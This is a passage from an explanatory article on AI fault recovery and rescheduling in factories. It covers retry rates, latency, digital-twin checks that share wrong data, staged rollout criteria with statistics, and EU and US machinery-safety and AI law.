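After being told what was wrong, the model recovered in only 44% of the runs that needed correcting when the pump was weakened, and 33% when the sensor was faulty. It recovered in all such runs with the other three faults. Trying again can fix a slip, but a model that has misunderstood the fault tends to repeat its mistake.

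In the reactor, the older model mostly failed with the stuck valve because it used up its five retries without finding an acceptable plan. The researchers counted a handover to the fallback as a failure, even though the plant might have kept running, so the success rates measure how often the AI solved the problem and shouldn't be read as plant safety rates.

The feedback that makes retries useful can conflict with security. Under the NAMUR scheme, the sender of a request can see the request's progress but not how the plant works inside. This protects the plant from outsiders, but a model that receives only a notice that its plan failed has little information to use when it tries again. A plant that runs the model on its own premises can more safely give it detailed reasons for the failure.

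A system with an error rate of nearly 5% could still succeed in 60 out of 60 runs, and these runs repeated the same few faults. The study did not compare the models with a conventional program, which could probably store a response to each of five known faults in a mixing unit. The system would also not be safe with unfamiliar faults, because the digital twin can only test faults that engineers have already modelled.

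### Which processes can wait half a minute

In the mixing unit, a run took 33 seconds on average with the newer model and 41 with the older one. In the reactor, the newer model took longer, averaging 52 seconds compared with 43. Each call to the model took two or three seconds. Retrieving data, simulating the plan, checking it and repeating these steps took up most of the rest, so a faster model alone would not make the system fast.

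According to the paper, these times are acceptable for batch processes and for supervisory control, where somebody has to act every few seconds or minutes. They are too slow for processes that need a response in milliseconds, so the PLC should handle a jammed spindle or an open guard.

Between these extremes, the plant has to leave time for the safety system to act. Suppose a tank will overflow in 90 seconds and a safe shutdown takes 30. The AI then has 60 seconds to finish. The average run would finish in time, but slow runs must too, and the study reports only averages. If the tank would overflow in 50 seconds, the AI would have 20 seconds and would rarely finish.

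Rescheduling usually allows more time. M1's repair takes three hours, so half a minute of checking hardly matters. Even when a whole line is stopped, half a minute of checking adds far less downtime than a planner's five-minute review.

### When the twin has the same wrong data

A digital twin is a weak check on the AI if both use the same data. If the manufacturing execution system (MES) lists machine M3 as idle while it is open for servicing, the scheduler moves job A there. The action mask and the fixed rules allow the move, and the twin predicts no problem. Their agreement adds no evidence that the plan will work, because they all rely on the same incorrect entry. The interlock on M3's guard prevents an accident, but the material for job A still goes to the wrong machine.

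The loss of protection is easy to calculate. Let p be the share of plans that are wrong, s the share of those errors that also affect the twin, and c the share of the remaining errors that the twin catches. The share of plans that are wrong and still pass is

p × (s + (1 − s)(1 − c))

With p = 2% and c = 90%, the share that gets through is 0.2% if the twin has independent data (s = 0). If half of the errors also affect the twin (s = 0.5), the share is 1.1%. It would still be 1% if the twin caught all the errors that don't affect it.

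The fault-recovery study did not test this case. Its plants were themselves simulations, and it assumed that the twin represented them well. Wang and colleagues describe a related gap in their simulated experiment. The light detector always reports a count of zero, so any actions a program would take only after a different reading go unchecked. A factory plan with the rule "if the part fails inspection, send it to M3" likewise needs to be tested with both a pass and a fail.

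A second copy of the same check would not help. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that duplicated computing remains vulnerable to faults that the copies share, and recommends different algorithms or different kinds of sensors. In the example, the gateway could read the guard switch on M3 directly before releasing the move, which would be more useful than another simulation based on the MES.

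A twin can also be accurate when engineers install it and become inaccurate later. Many systems compare its predictions with what happens and raise an alarm when the error grows. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) warns that this method can detect a change late, especially a gradual one. If M3 now needs nine hours for A instead of six, a system that checks only the finishing time will detect the error after the plan has failed. Checking progress after each part would reveal it sooner.

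If the plant automatically refits the twin and the detector to the same readings from a failing bearing, both may then treat the fault as normal. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) says more generally that updating a twin's models without validation raises fundamental concerns about credibility and safety.

Engineers can test for shared errors. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin Under Sensor Drift* (2026) runs a simulated building with correct readings and with corrupted ones, and separately measures the sensor error, the change in the decision and the physical result. A factory could do the same by giving the scheduler a false machine status in simulation while using the true one to calculate the result. The plant could then buy independent sensors to catch the errors that would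 lose hours of production, rather than those that would change nothing.

### A plan that passes every check

A plan can be bad without breaking any rule or relying on a wrong machine status. In the mirror experiment, the agent's recipe passed the software's checks with no findings and ran to the end without an alarm. The pairs of layers should have been 6.85 nanometres thick, but in two mirrors made from this recipe they were 8.25 and 8.19 nanometres, about 20% too thick. Carbon had built up 30% faster than the rate in the laboratory's calibration record.

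In another run, the operator forgot to load the holder, and the machine completed every step with it empty because it had no sensor to detect this. In both cases, the team found the problem only by measuring the result. Once the agent received the measurements, its next two recipes had thickness errors of 2.3% and 0.8%, within the 3% limit the team had set before the runs began.

The same can happen when A moves to M3. Suppose A is a batch of 60 parts and the clamp on M3 is slightly out of line, so every part comes out too narrow. None of the checks stops the move. M3 is idle, so the mask allows it. The guard is closed and the temperatures are normal, so the interlocks stay open. The request is complete, the new settings are in range and this is the first move of the day. The twin predicts a makespan of 11 hours, compared with 13 hours for waiting. The log records all of this correctly.

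Measuring the first part before making the others would catch the problem. M3 takes six minutes per part, so if the measurement takes ten minutes, staff know after 16 minutes and lose one part instead of 60. If the part is good, the check increases the makespan from 11 hours to 11 hours and 10 minutes. A plant can require this check whenever the system automatically moves work to a different machine. The check covers only what staff measure, so a part with the right width and a hidden crack would still pass.

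### Undoing a change

Rolling back a schedule restores the old plan in the MES but doesn't move A's material, which stays beside M3. After the false alarm on M1, leaving A there was faster than returning to the old plan. The software should therefore treat a rollback as one more plan and compare it with the alternatives.

The system also needs information about what the machines actually did. Penkov and colleagues found that the control software replied as soon as it accepted a command, before the command had any effect. In one case, it accepted a wrongly formatted command and discarded it without a log entry. The caller had every reason to think that a power supply was on, but it was off. They recommend reading the device's state after every command. When the connection fails, their software resends requests for data but not commands that change something, because the machine may already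 have carried them out. A scheduler that resent "start a batch of A" without checking could make the batch twice.

A useful log includes the machine's state before and after each action, as well as the data, model version and limits behind that action. Wang and colleagues use a log that allows new entries but no changes to old ones, so that staff can reconstruct what the agent did.

The fallback also has to be prepared in advance. In the mirror machine, pausing after a fault did not close any valves or stop any gas, because nobody had defined a safe holding state. A full shutdown took about 30 seconds, but an open message box could stall it until someone dismissed the box, which could take hours on a night shift. NAMUR's NE 194 calls for a watchdog that checks whether the outside software is still running, and for a defined way to switch that software off. A factory should rehearse the switch-off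 with jobs in progress, because jobs will be running when the switch-off is needed.

### Introducing the system in stages

A plant can find many of these gaps before the AI controls anything. Sha and colleagues proposed that a new controller first run beside the old one, with its output "monitored but not used". The new controller takes over only once its output has settled, and the system can switch back automatically if the changeover fails. ENEOS followed a similar sequence before its AI set any valves. The table adapts this approach to rescheduling, with example criteria that a plant would adjust to its own losses.

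| Stage | What the software does | Go on when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past data | Replans recorded disruptions | All of 299 plans are feasible, and on average they beat the plant's best simple rule | The software or its limits change |
| Silent running | Plans live disruptions, but staff don't see or use its plans | A planner later accepts 59 plans in a row, and the twin predicts the staff's own finishing times to within 5% in nine cases out of ten | The twin no longer meets that standard |
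| Advisory use | Proposes plans for approval | 149 proposals in a row are right, and reviewers catch as many planted errors as the plant assumed | Four of the last 50 proposals are wrong |
| Limited closed loop | Makes reversible moves within set limits and asks about the rest | 149 checked moves in a row are right; the plant then adds one new type of move | Four of the last 50 checked moves are wrong, or one error is irreversible |

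Replaying past records takes few resources, but the records show only what happened under the staff's plans. Engineers have to simulate what the AI's plans would have achieved, so any error in the digital twin affects the results. A simulator can also be wrong in details. Penkov and colleagues tested recipes on an emulator first, and had to correct an instruction based on the emulator because the real machine behaved differently. Silent running allows a fairer test of the twin, because engineers can compare its prediction for the staff's plan with the measured result.

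Under the same assumptions as before, 59 correct plans in a row show with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 5%. A run of 149 lowers that limit to 2%, and a run of 299 lowers it to 1%. At three disruptions a day, silent running takes about 20 days to produce 59 plans. A single error need not restart the count, because one error in 236 proposals also shows that the rate is at most 2%.

The criterion for going back has to allow for some errors by chance. If the true error rate is 2%, the chance of four or more errors in 50 moves is about 2%, so the plant will seldom withdraw a good system. If the rate has risen to 10%, the chance of that many errors is 75%. But collecting 50 moves takes 17 days, so the plant also needs triggers that act immediately, such as a breached limit, a lost sensor or a job that moves twice.

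When a factory switches to a new model, the system should return to silent running, even if the supplier describes the new model as an improvement. The two models in the fault-recovery study came from the same company and had the same instructions, but with a weakened pump, one failed half of its runs and the other failed none. The system should also return to silent running when the factory adds a new product or machine, at least for the moves that the addition affects.

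Withdrawal also needs a procedure for work in progress. The plant first blocks new automatic moves and cancels those that have not started. A planner then decides whether to finish each job on its current machine or move it back. Meanwhile, a right-shift or a dispatching rule handles new disruptions. If nobody is available to decide, the safest default for most jobs is to stay where they are, unless the machine itself is the problem.

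## Which parts of the system safety law covers

Safety law deals mainly with injuries, so it covers only part of a system that detects faults and reschedules jobs. It distinguishes safety functions from performance functions, which improve output, cost or quality. A machine function is a safety function if its failure could immediately raise the risk of injury, as with the interlock on M3's guard. Safety law does not stop a company from selling a scheduler that makes slow plans, as long as those plans can't hurt anyone.

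Official definitions of a safety function differ slightly. IEC 61508, the basic international standard for safety-related control systems, ties each safety function to a specific hazardous event, such as a hand entering a press. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, defines it as a function that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. The EU's AI Act uses the wider term "safety component", which includes any component whose failure endangers people, whatever its purpose, and so could include a scheduler even though schedulers aren't sold as protective devices.

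### Three cases

An AI program that stops a press when a camera shows a hand near it performs a safety function, because its purpose is to protect the hand. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the similar example of a vision system that stops a robot when it detects a person in the robot's cell.

The program also has to be fast enough for the press to stop before a hand reaches it. A hand moving at 2 metres a second travels 2 × (0.1 + 0.15) = 0.5 metres if the program takes 0.1 seconds to recognise it and the press takes 0.15 seconds to stop, so the camera has to detect the hand at least half a metre from the press. If the program sometimes needs 0.2 seconds, the distance rises to 0.7 metres, and a hand correctly detected at half a metre can reach the press before it stops.

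A scheduler that only changes the sequence of jobs A and C has a performance function. At worst, it delays an order, and the Commission does not count purely financial loss as endangerment. The draft makes a similar distinction for household heating. Software that adjusts combustion in a gas appliance can be a safety component because a failure could produce carbon monoxide, but software that plans heating times is not one if a failure causes only discomfort or higher bills.

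A scheduler is harder to classify when its plan could affect someone's safety. Suppose it sends job A to M3 while a technician is servicing the machine. If the technician has locked off the power and M3's interlock works independently of the scheduler, the only consequence is that material goes to the wrong place. But if the plant relies on the scheduler's list of available machines to keep M3 still, a wrong entry could injure the technician, and the scheduler may count as a safety component. The Commission requires more than a theoretical possibility of harm, so the classification depends on how the plant has connected the software.

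The same applies when a plan speeds up a station where people work. If the press runs faster and needs 0.25 seconds to stop instead of 0.15, the camera has to detect a hand 0.7 metres away, so a half-metre zone is too short. A faster pace can also strain workers even if nothing hits them. The Machinery Regulation's ergonomic principles for designers include avoiding a "machine-determined work rate".

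A fault detector, too, may or may not have a safety function. Under the Commission's draft, detecting worn parts is a safety function if the parts' failure could hurt people and the software's maker intends the detection to prevent that harm. A detector sold to reduce downtime on M1 has a performance function, but the same program has a safety function if its maker sells it to warn staff before a spindle breaks and throws out metal. If a plant cancels its safety inspections because it trusts the downtime detector, a missed fault could endanger people even though the maker never intended that use.

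### How reliable a safety function has to be

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. Engineers estimate the risk without the function and choose the level that would make that risk tolerable. The table gives the range of failure rates for each level.

| Level | Needed at most once a year: chance of failing when needed | Needed more often: dangerous failures per hour |
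|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

ISO 13849-1, a standard for machinery, uses performance levels from a to e. Level d covers the same range of probability of dangerous failure per hour as SIL 2, and level e the same range as SIL 3. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), a performance level depends on the structure of the circuit, the average time before a part fails dangerously, the share of dangerous failures that the system detects, and whether one cause could disable several parts at once.

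A scheduler can make a machine more dangerous without performing a safety function. Suppose M3's interlock fails to block one in 1,000 attempts to start the machine with its guard open. If there is one attempt every ten years, a dangerous start happens on average once in 10,000 years. If a new scheduler makes one attempt a year, that becomes once in 1,000 years, although the interlock is the same. If the scheduler makes one every month, the hourly limits apply and engineers have to assess the interlock again.

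### Why learned components fit the standards badly

The failure rates in the table cover random hardware failures, such as a relay that sticks. To prevent design errors, the standards rely on a controlled development process in which engineers specify what the software must do and test it against the specification. A neural network's failure to detect a grey glove is closer to a design error, because the network will miss the glove again if given the same image. But the network's behaviour comes from training data, so engineers have no written rule to correct.

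Testing alone can't fill this gap. Suppose the camera could miss a hand at most once in a million hours, the SIL 2 limit for dangerous failures. If a hand comes near the press 100 times an hour, the camera may miss only one in 100 million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300 million correct detections in a row, or roughly 340 years at one press. The test images would also have to represent every glove, sleeve and lighting condition in later use.

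ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI and functional safety, also states that training can favour common cases over rare but critical ones, and that a model that keeps learning moves away from the behaviour engineers tested. It notes that mature functional-safety standards did not cover AI and that some explicitly forbade it. The Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces the report's text in *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

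*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) describes another approach, AMLAS, in which developers document a safety argument at each stage of building a learned component. The argument applies only to a particular system and its conditions of use, so a supplier can't certify a policy once for every factory.

Language-model agents are even harder to verify. In *Agent Manufacturing*, Zhang (2026) calls this an open research problem because the agents can change how they coordinate work while the plant is running. The nine cyber agencies' advice against using language models for safety decisions fits this assessment. A plant can instead guard AI-controlled equipment with conventional safety functions, such as interlocks. This is one of the three uses that TR 5469 covers.

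### The ISO/IEC documents on AI and functional safety

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems*, the original version of TR 5469, came out in January 2024 and is still listed as current. It is a technical report, so it gives information but sets no requirements for products to meet.

A three-part technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to go further. Part 1 contains requirements for use alongside existing functional-safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards institute DIN. Part 2 gives guidance and part 3 gives examples. Part 3 was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*).

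### EU law in December 2026

New machines in the EU still fall under the Machinery Directive of 2006, which the Machinery Regulation will replace in January. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed how the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act interact.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Regulation 2026/1744 enters into force and removes machinery from the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk requirements |
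| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation starts to apply |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk requirements start to apply to listed uses, including some in employment |
| 2 August 2028 | Deadline for AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation to apply |

The Commission must write these AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary law that the European Parliament or the Council can block. These acts must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy and incident reporting. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* refers to an "equivalent" level of health and safety, but the legal text requires protection "consistent" with the AI Act, which may give the Commission more discretion.

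Regulation 2026/1744 also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, automation or quality control does not qualify, unless its failure "would endanger health and safety". A scheduler that only reorders jobs is therefore not a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone, such as a technician.

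The law is less clear about a scheduler whose failure could wreck a machine but not hurt anyone. The main definition mentions property, but the exception for dangerous optimisation software does not. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) predate this wording. They also state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

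A safety component is high-risk only if it also belongs to a product that requires third-party assessment. The Machinery Regulation requires this assessment for machine-learning components that perform safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The testing company Intertek (2025) points out that the regulation does not define that phrase. A camera program that keeps learning in the plant easily fits it, but one that engineers train once and then freeze may not.

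A frozen camera program would probably still need independent assessment. Devices that detect people are another listed category, and their makers can assess their own products only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Products that meet these European standards are presumed to comply with the law. No harmonised standards for AI are available yet under the Machinery Regulation, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article by EUROGIP, a French body that deals with occupational risks.

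The Machinery Regulation also protects people from a bad scheduler by setting requirements for the machine. M3 must not start unexpectedly, and connecting another device to it must not create a hazardous situation. Its maker therefore has to consider what happens if a scheduler sends the wrong command. *Converging Safety and Security* (2026) describes a draft standard, prEN 50742, on how connections and corrupted data can affect safety functions.

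The Machinery Regulation sets extra requirements for self-evolving control systems. They must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. The machine must also allow data on safety-related decisions to be recorded, and this data must remain available for a year.

A scheduler can be high-risk under the AI Act for a reason unrelated to machine safety, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that allocates tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits. Software that gives a job to whichever technician has worked fastest is probably on that list, but software that moves job A to M3 is not.

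### The dispute over moving machinery

Supporters of the change wanted to avoid duplicate work. A press with an AI camera could have fallen under two sets of rules, but according to EUROGIP, the manufacturer should now need only one conformity assessment. EUROGIP describes the aim as reorganising the obligations, not removing them. Parliament adopted the text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. KAN, the German body that represents occupational safety in standardisation, says in its notice *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the change for machinery came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

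The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) objects in an article published by Social Europe that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication, that nobody knows how completely the safeguards will carry over, and that workers could wait until August 2028 for them. Makers may rely on AI Act standards in the meantime, but the ETUC points out that standards can't create a protection missing from the law. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and does not brake.

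Machinery would have waited until 2028 even if the AI Act's requirements still applied to it directly, because the same regulation postponed them to that date for AI in other regulated products. The Machinery Regulation will also apply from January 2027, and it requires independent assessment of self-evolving safety components. The ETUC's concern about what happens after 2028 is stronger. If the Commission is late or leaves something out, the AI Act's requirements will not fill the gap, because they no longer apply directly to machinery.

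The list of AI Act provisions that the delegated acts must reflect omits Article 26, which requires companies that use high-risk AI to assign competent people to oversee it and to inform workers before using it at the workplace. Factories will still have duties under general workplace-safety law, but the list does not require the Commission to carry over those in Article 26.

### What US employers have to do

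In the US, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. This duty applies whether a person or a program made the schedule. The US has no general federal system for approving AI used in machinery before it is sold.

Under Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rules, workers generally must isolate a machine that could start unexpectedly from its energy source, and lock or tag the isolating device, before servicing it. A push button or other control circuit does not count as isolation, so neither does marking M3 "unavailable" in the MES.

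OSHA requires hand-sensing devices on mechanical power presses to be far enough from the danger point that the press can stop before a hand moving at 63 inches (1.6 metres) a second reaches it. If a fault occurs inside the device, the press must still be able to stop, and the next stroke must be blocked. A camera program based on machine learning would have difficulty meeting this fault requirement, because it may fail to recognise a hand without giving any sign of a fault.

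Federal law places fewer limits on a scheduler that only makes people work faster. Congress repealed OSHA's ergonomics rule in 2001, so the main federal protection is employers' general duty to prevent serious recognised hazards.

### Who answers for a harmful schedule

In the EU, the manufacturer declares that a machine meets the safety requirements and takes responsibility for its compliance. The Machinery Regulation also treats a company as a manufacturer if it builds a machine for its own use. Machines that are arranged and controlled to work as a whole count as one machine, so an integrator who builds a production line can be its manufacturer. The line's risk assessment then has to cover dangers that arise between the machines.

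A company can also become the manufacturer by making a substantial modification, including a digital one. A change is substantial if the original maker did not plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires either new protective devices that alter the existing safety controls or extra measures for stability or strength. Installing a scheduler that only reorders jobs is not a substantial modification. Letting the scheduler start M3 remotely could be one if M3 then needs a new guard wired into its safety controls.

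The plant operator has separate duties as an employer. A 1989 EU directive requires employers to protect workers in every aspect of their work, even when they hire outside experts. The table applies these rules to M3. Several companies can share responsibility, and the details depend on national law.

| What went wrong | Who is mainly responsible |
|---|---|
| M3's interlock had a design error | The maker of M3 |
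| An integrator connected the scheduler so that it bypassed the interlock | The integrator, and the plant as employer |
| The plant's own engineers made that connection | The plant, as employer and possibly as manufacturer |
| The plant let technicians rely on the MES instead of locking off the power | The plant, as employer |
| The plan lost a shift's production but endangered nobody | The party that bears the loss under the contracts |

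The maker of the scheduling software can also be liable. The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. In most US states, workers' compensation pays injured employees without proof of fault and usually prevents them from suing their employer, so they may sue the maker of the machine instead.

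The directive does not cover a factory's lost production. If the scheduler wastes eight hours, the plant can recover the loss only under its contract or national law. A contract can state who sets the operating envelope, who keeps the machine records correct and who pays when a plan within the agreed limits still goes wrong.
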